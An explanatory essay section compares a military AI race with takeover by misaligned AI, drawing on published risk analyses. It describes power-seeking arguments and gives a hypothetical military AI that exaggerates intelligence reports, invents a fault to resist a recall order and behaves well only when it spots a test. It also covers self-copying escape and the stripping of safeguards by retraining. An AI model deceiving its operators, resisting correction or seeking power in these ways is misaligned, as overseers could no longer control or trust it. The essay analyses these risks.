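*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI. The military race scenario fits the race category, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also regard as structural. However, the race they describe rushes people into handing decisions to AI until humanity loses power altogether, whereas in the military race scenario a few people keep that power and use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) splits the scenario across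 several headings, with autonomous weapons under misuse, concentrated power and value lock-in under systemic risks, and race dynamics in a separate group.

### Dominance or extinction

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups experts by what they expect to happen. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation.

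The dominance and extinction doctrines make similar assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but differ on whether its operators can control it. The military race scenario starts from the dominance doctrine's assumptions, but does not assume, as some of the doctrine's supporters hope, that democracies will win and then offer their rivals a deal. It covers what happens if several governments act on the doctrine at once, or if the winner prefers to rule.

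Many experts give some weight to both views. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterring AI projects with sabotage, think the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals. They also think an unrestrained intelligence explosion would probably lead to people losing control of AI.

### Why misaligned AI might seek power

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a leading statement of the argument that misaligned AI could take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who draw on Carlsmith and others, reason roughly as follows:

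- Developers have strong incentives to build AI agents that can plan and pursue goals by themselves.
- Such an agent may end up with goals its developers didn't intend.
- Power, resources and survival are useful for achieving almost any goal, so the agent has a reason to seek them.
- If it is capable enough to take power from humanity, it has a reason to do that too, because people could otherwise interfere with its plans.

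A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric project. They also explain that developers may not notice the AI's wrong goals in time, because training rewards what an AI does without showing why it does it. An AI might guard its country's satellites because it has learned to protect the country, or because it has learned to protect anything that gives it information. Both goals would earn the same rewards until the AI had to choose between the country and the satellites.

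One objection Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider is that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount. An AI that wants to win a chess tournament will probably gain more from studying chess than from conquering the world, which would also be risky. They reply that this is true for limited goals, but that more power is always useful for a goal without an end, such as maximising pleasure. An AI far superior to humans might also find conquest easy, and could study chess at the same time.

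The other objection is that an AI may have a collection of habits that apply in different situations rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that gaining power might become one of those habits if it was useful in training. They also expect any AI capable enough to count as AGI to be able to plan. They consider the argument credible but think that establishing it would require extensive experimental evidence.

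An order to keep the country safe can never be completed, unlike an order to win a particular battle. Military AI systems with broad strategic tasks might therefore have more reason to keep accumulating power than systems that only plan supply routes.

### The two catastrophes compared

| | Military race catastrophe | Misaligned AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals does the AI pursue? | Those of a government, an army or a few leaders | Its own, which nobody intended |
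| What fails? | Diplomacy, deterrence and limits on leaders' power | Training, testing and control of the AI |
| Warning signs | Secret state projects, refused inspections, forces on high alert, leaders removing officials who object | AI that deceives testers, exceeds its instructions or resists shutdown |
| Likely harm | Mass death in a war or lasting tyranny, with extinction less likely | Extinction or permanent loss of human control |
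| Who benefits? | The winning leaders and their supporters, if anyone wins | Probably no human group for long |
| Which remedies work? | Treaties, inspections, hotlines, divided command and AI that refuses illegal orders | Alignment research, thorough testing, limits on what AI can access and time to do all this |

People disagree about how to compare these harms. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere and thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees should be more willing to risk a tyranny than an uncontrolled superintelligence. But the comparison is harder if AI could make the tyranny last for thousands of years.

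Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Courts and elections can do little to stop a powerful enough AI that has escaped human control and is trying to take over. But whether people misuse an obedient AI depends on who has access to it, what they want and who is watching them, so political reforms could still prevent some military catastrophes after the AI exists.

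### The same crisis with two causes

Suppose a military AI reports that it has found all six of a rival's missile submarines. It recommends following them with underwater drones that it controls directly, because human operators would react too slowly. The president agrees. Within a week the rival's crews notice the drones, and its government fears a disarming strike. It puts its missiles on high alert and threatens to launch unless the drones leave within 24 hours.

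If the AI is obedient, it reported honestly and recommended the drones because the president had told it to find a way to threaten the submarines. If she orders the drones home, they will turn round, and the two governments can use a hotline to agree on how far apart their vessels must stay. The danger is that she won't give the order, perhaps because her generals tell her that their advantage will be gone by summer. If war follows, there will be a record of a person authorising every step.

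If the AI is misaligned, it may have found only two of the submarines and exaggerated the number because controlling the drones would help it pursue a goal it picked up in training, such as gaining as much equipment as possible. When the president orders the drones home, the AI reports a communications fault and leaves them where they are. She then repeats this false explanation over the hotline. However much she wants peace, she can't end the crisis until someone discovers the lie and takes the drones away from the AI.

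The rival might not be able to tell these crises apart, because a government that was deliberately keeping its drones in place could also blame a communications fault. The president's navy could test the AI beforehand by ordering the drones home during an exercise, but a misaligned AI might recognise the exercise and obey. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

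### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a country may lose to its rival, the race may cause a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. They regard the first two as familiar from earlier arms races, and the third as new and possibly far worse. No authority stands above states today. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could become that authority, but if its superintelligence escaped control, the AI might become it instead.

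A race makes loss of control more likely partly because it reduces safety work, as in Armstrong's model. Rendall and colleagues add that a race makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

Even careful developers may disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everybody. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few could have competed with the leading laboratories.

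Military requirements could also make the AI harder to control. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence built for military dominance to act autonomously, because much of its military value would depend on this. A state may also train it to expand the state's power. If the training goes slightly wrong, the AI might learn to seek power in general, although nobody has shown how likely this is.

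Rendall and colleagues mention that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, but abuse of power by the winning country's own leaders isn't one of the three main dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the misuse of aligned AGI as a catastrophic risk in its own right. They add that a society that prevents misuse for some time might still suffer it later, when the people in charge, the institutions or the technology change. Being first to build an aligned AGI therefore doesn't eliminate the danger.

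Rival governments share an interest in preventing an AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think countries could likewise share alignment methods, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But a shared method could also improve a rival's weapons.

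### How alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. These methods make AI predictable and useful, and whoever controls the AI can often use the same methods to give it different goals.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then use its scores to train the original AI. Constitutional AI is similar, but an AI model provides the feedback instead of people. Developers generally use both methods to make AI helpful, honest and harmless.

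Helpfulness and honesty make an AI a better tool for anyone, including someone planning an attack. Harmlessness training is meant to stop it from helping such a person, but a small amount of further training can undo this. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In another method, representation engineering, researchers identify patterns of activity inside the AI that are associated with a quality such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. A secret police force could make an AI lie with the same method a company could use to make it more honest.

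The danger depends on who has access to the AI. An ordinary user can try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, but usually can't change its internal activity. Its designers can do both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a government could coerce designers into changing an AI's goals. In the military race scenario, a defence ministry that has taken over a laboratory could order the engineers to remove any safeguards it disliked, without needing to trick the AI.

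Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its principal's current goals but may not follow later changes, while a dynamically aligned one updates its goals to match. Suppose a defence minister is loyal to the constitution in March but decides to stage a coup in September. A statically aligned AI might refuse to help him, but a dynamically aligned one would. If he instead decides in September to end a war, the statically aligned AI might keep fighting. Static alignment therefore gives some protection against misuse but increases the risk of misalignment.

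Some invented numbers show how this trade-off could matter. Suppose the probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe is 0.3. If that doesn't happen, the probability that people cause one by misusing aligned AI is 0.2. The total risk is:

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44

| Case | Risk from misalignment | Risk of misuse if aligned | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
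| Better alignment with no effect on misuse | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Better alignment that makes misuse easier | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| A slower race that reduces both risks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

Cutting the misalignment risk to 0.1 is a great improvement if nothing else changes. But if the new methods also raise the risk of misuse to 0.4, the total risk is 0.46, slightly higher than before. The benefit disappears once the risk of misuse passes about 0.38. These totals count tyranny and extinction as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse might still prefer the total of 0.46, because the risk of misalignment is only 0.1.

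The trade-off isn't inevitable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many social measures to reduce both risks, including a slower race, outside assessments before release and clear liability for harm. They also recommend work on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. This could stop outsiders from tricking an AI, but would protect much less against a government that can retrain it.

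Other measures could have mixed effects. If a company publishes its model's weights, more people can misuse the model, but independent researchers can study it and power is less concentrated. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few alignment methods and acknowledge that their conclusion about misuse is speculative. Their conclusion is more convincing as a warning about who controls AI than as a reason to do less alignment research, because an unaligned superintelligence could be disastrous whoever owned it.

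### Could anyone keep a superintelligence obedient?

The military race scenario requires that someone can keep a superintelligence obedient. If nobody can, the winning government would lose power to its own AI, and misalignment would cause the catastrophe.

Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence that is determined to resist to small children trying to control an adult. People couldn't count on switching it off, because it might copy itself across the internet or persuade them to leave it running. It could also send its source code to weaker foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. According to Amadori and colleagues, nearly all experts who think superintelligence could soon be built agree that people couldn't control one built before the alignment problem was solved. The optimists among them think researchers will solve it in time.

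The comparison with children shows who would probably win such a struggle, but not that it would happen. Unlike children, who don't decide what adults want, developers train their AI and can discard versions that misbehave. Armies also have a strong reason to reject weapons that disobey. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an obedient AI would have its makers' help, which is another reason to expect the early leader in a race to be obedient. The weakness in all these arguments is that developers and generals can select only for behaviour they can observe, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity to disobey would pass the same tests as a loyal one.

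Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI can seek power without managing to take over. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

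Military AI near human level will probably obey most of the time. The incidents of 2026 show that such systems can exceed their instructions, but people can still detect and correct many failures. Obedience becomes a much less safe assumption as AI grows more capable than the people testing it. A fast takeoff could bring a government to that point within months, while its leaders still trusted the AI because of its early behavior.

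Much of the military race scenario, including a preventive war, could happen before AI becomes far more capable than its rulers. Lasting world domination, however, would require the AI to remain obedient after that point.

A dictator could also be wrong to think he was in charge. If keeping him in office served a misaligned superintelligence's goals, it might carry out most of his orders for years. To his subjects, this would look like an ordinary tyranny, and he might not discover that the AI had its own goals until he gave an order that conflicted with them.
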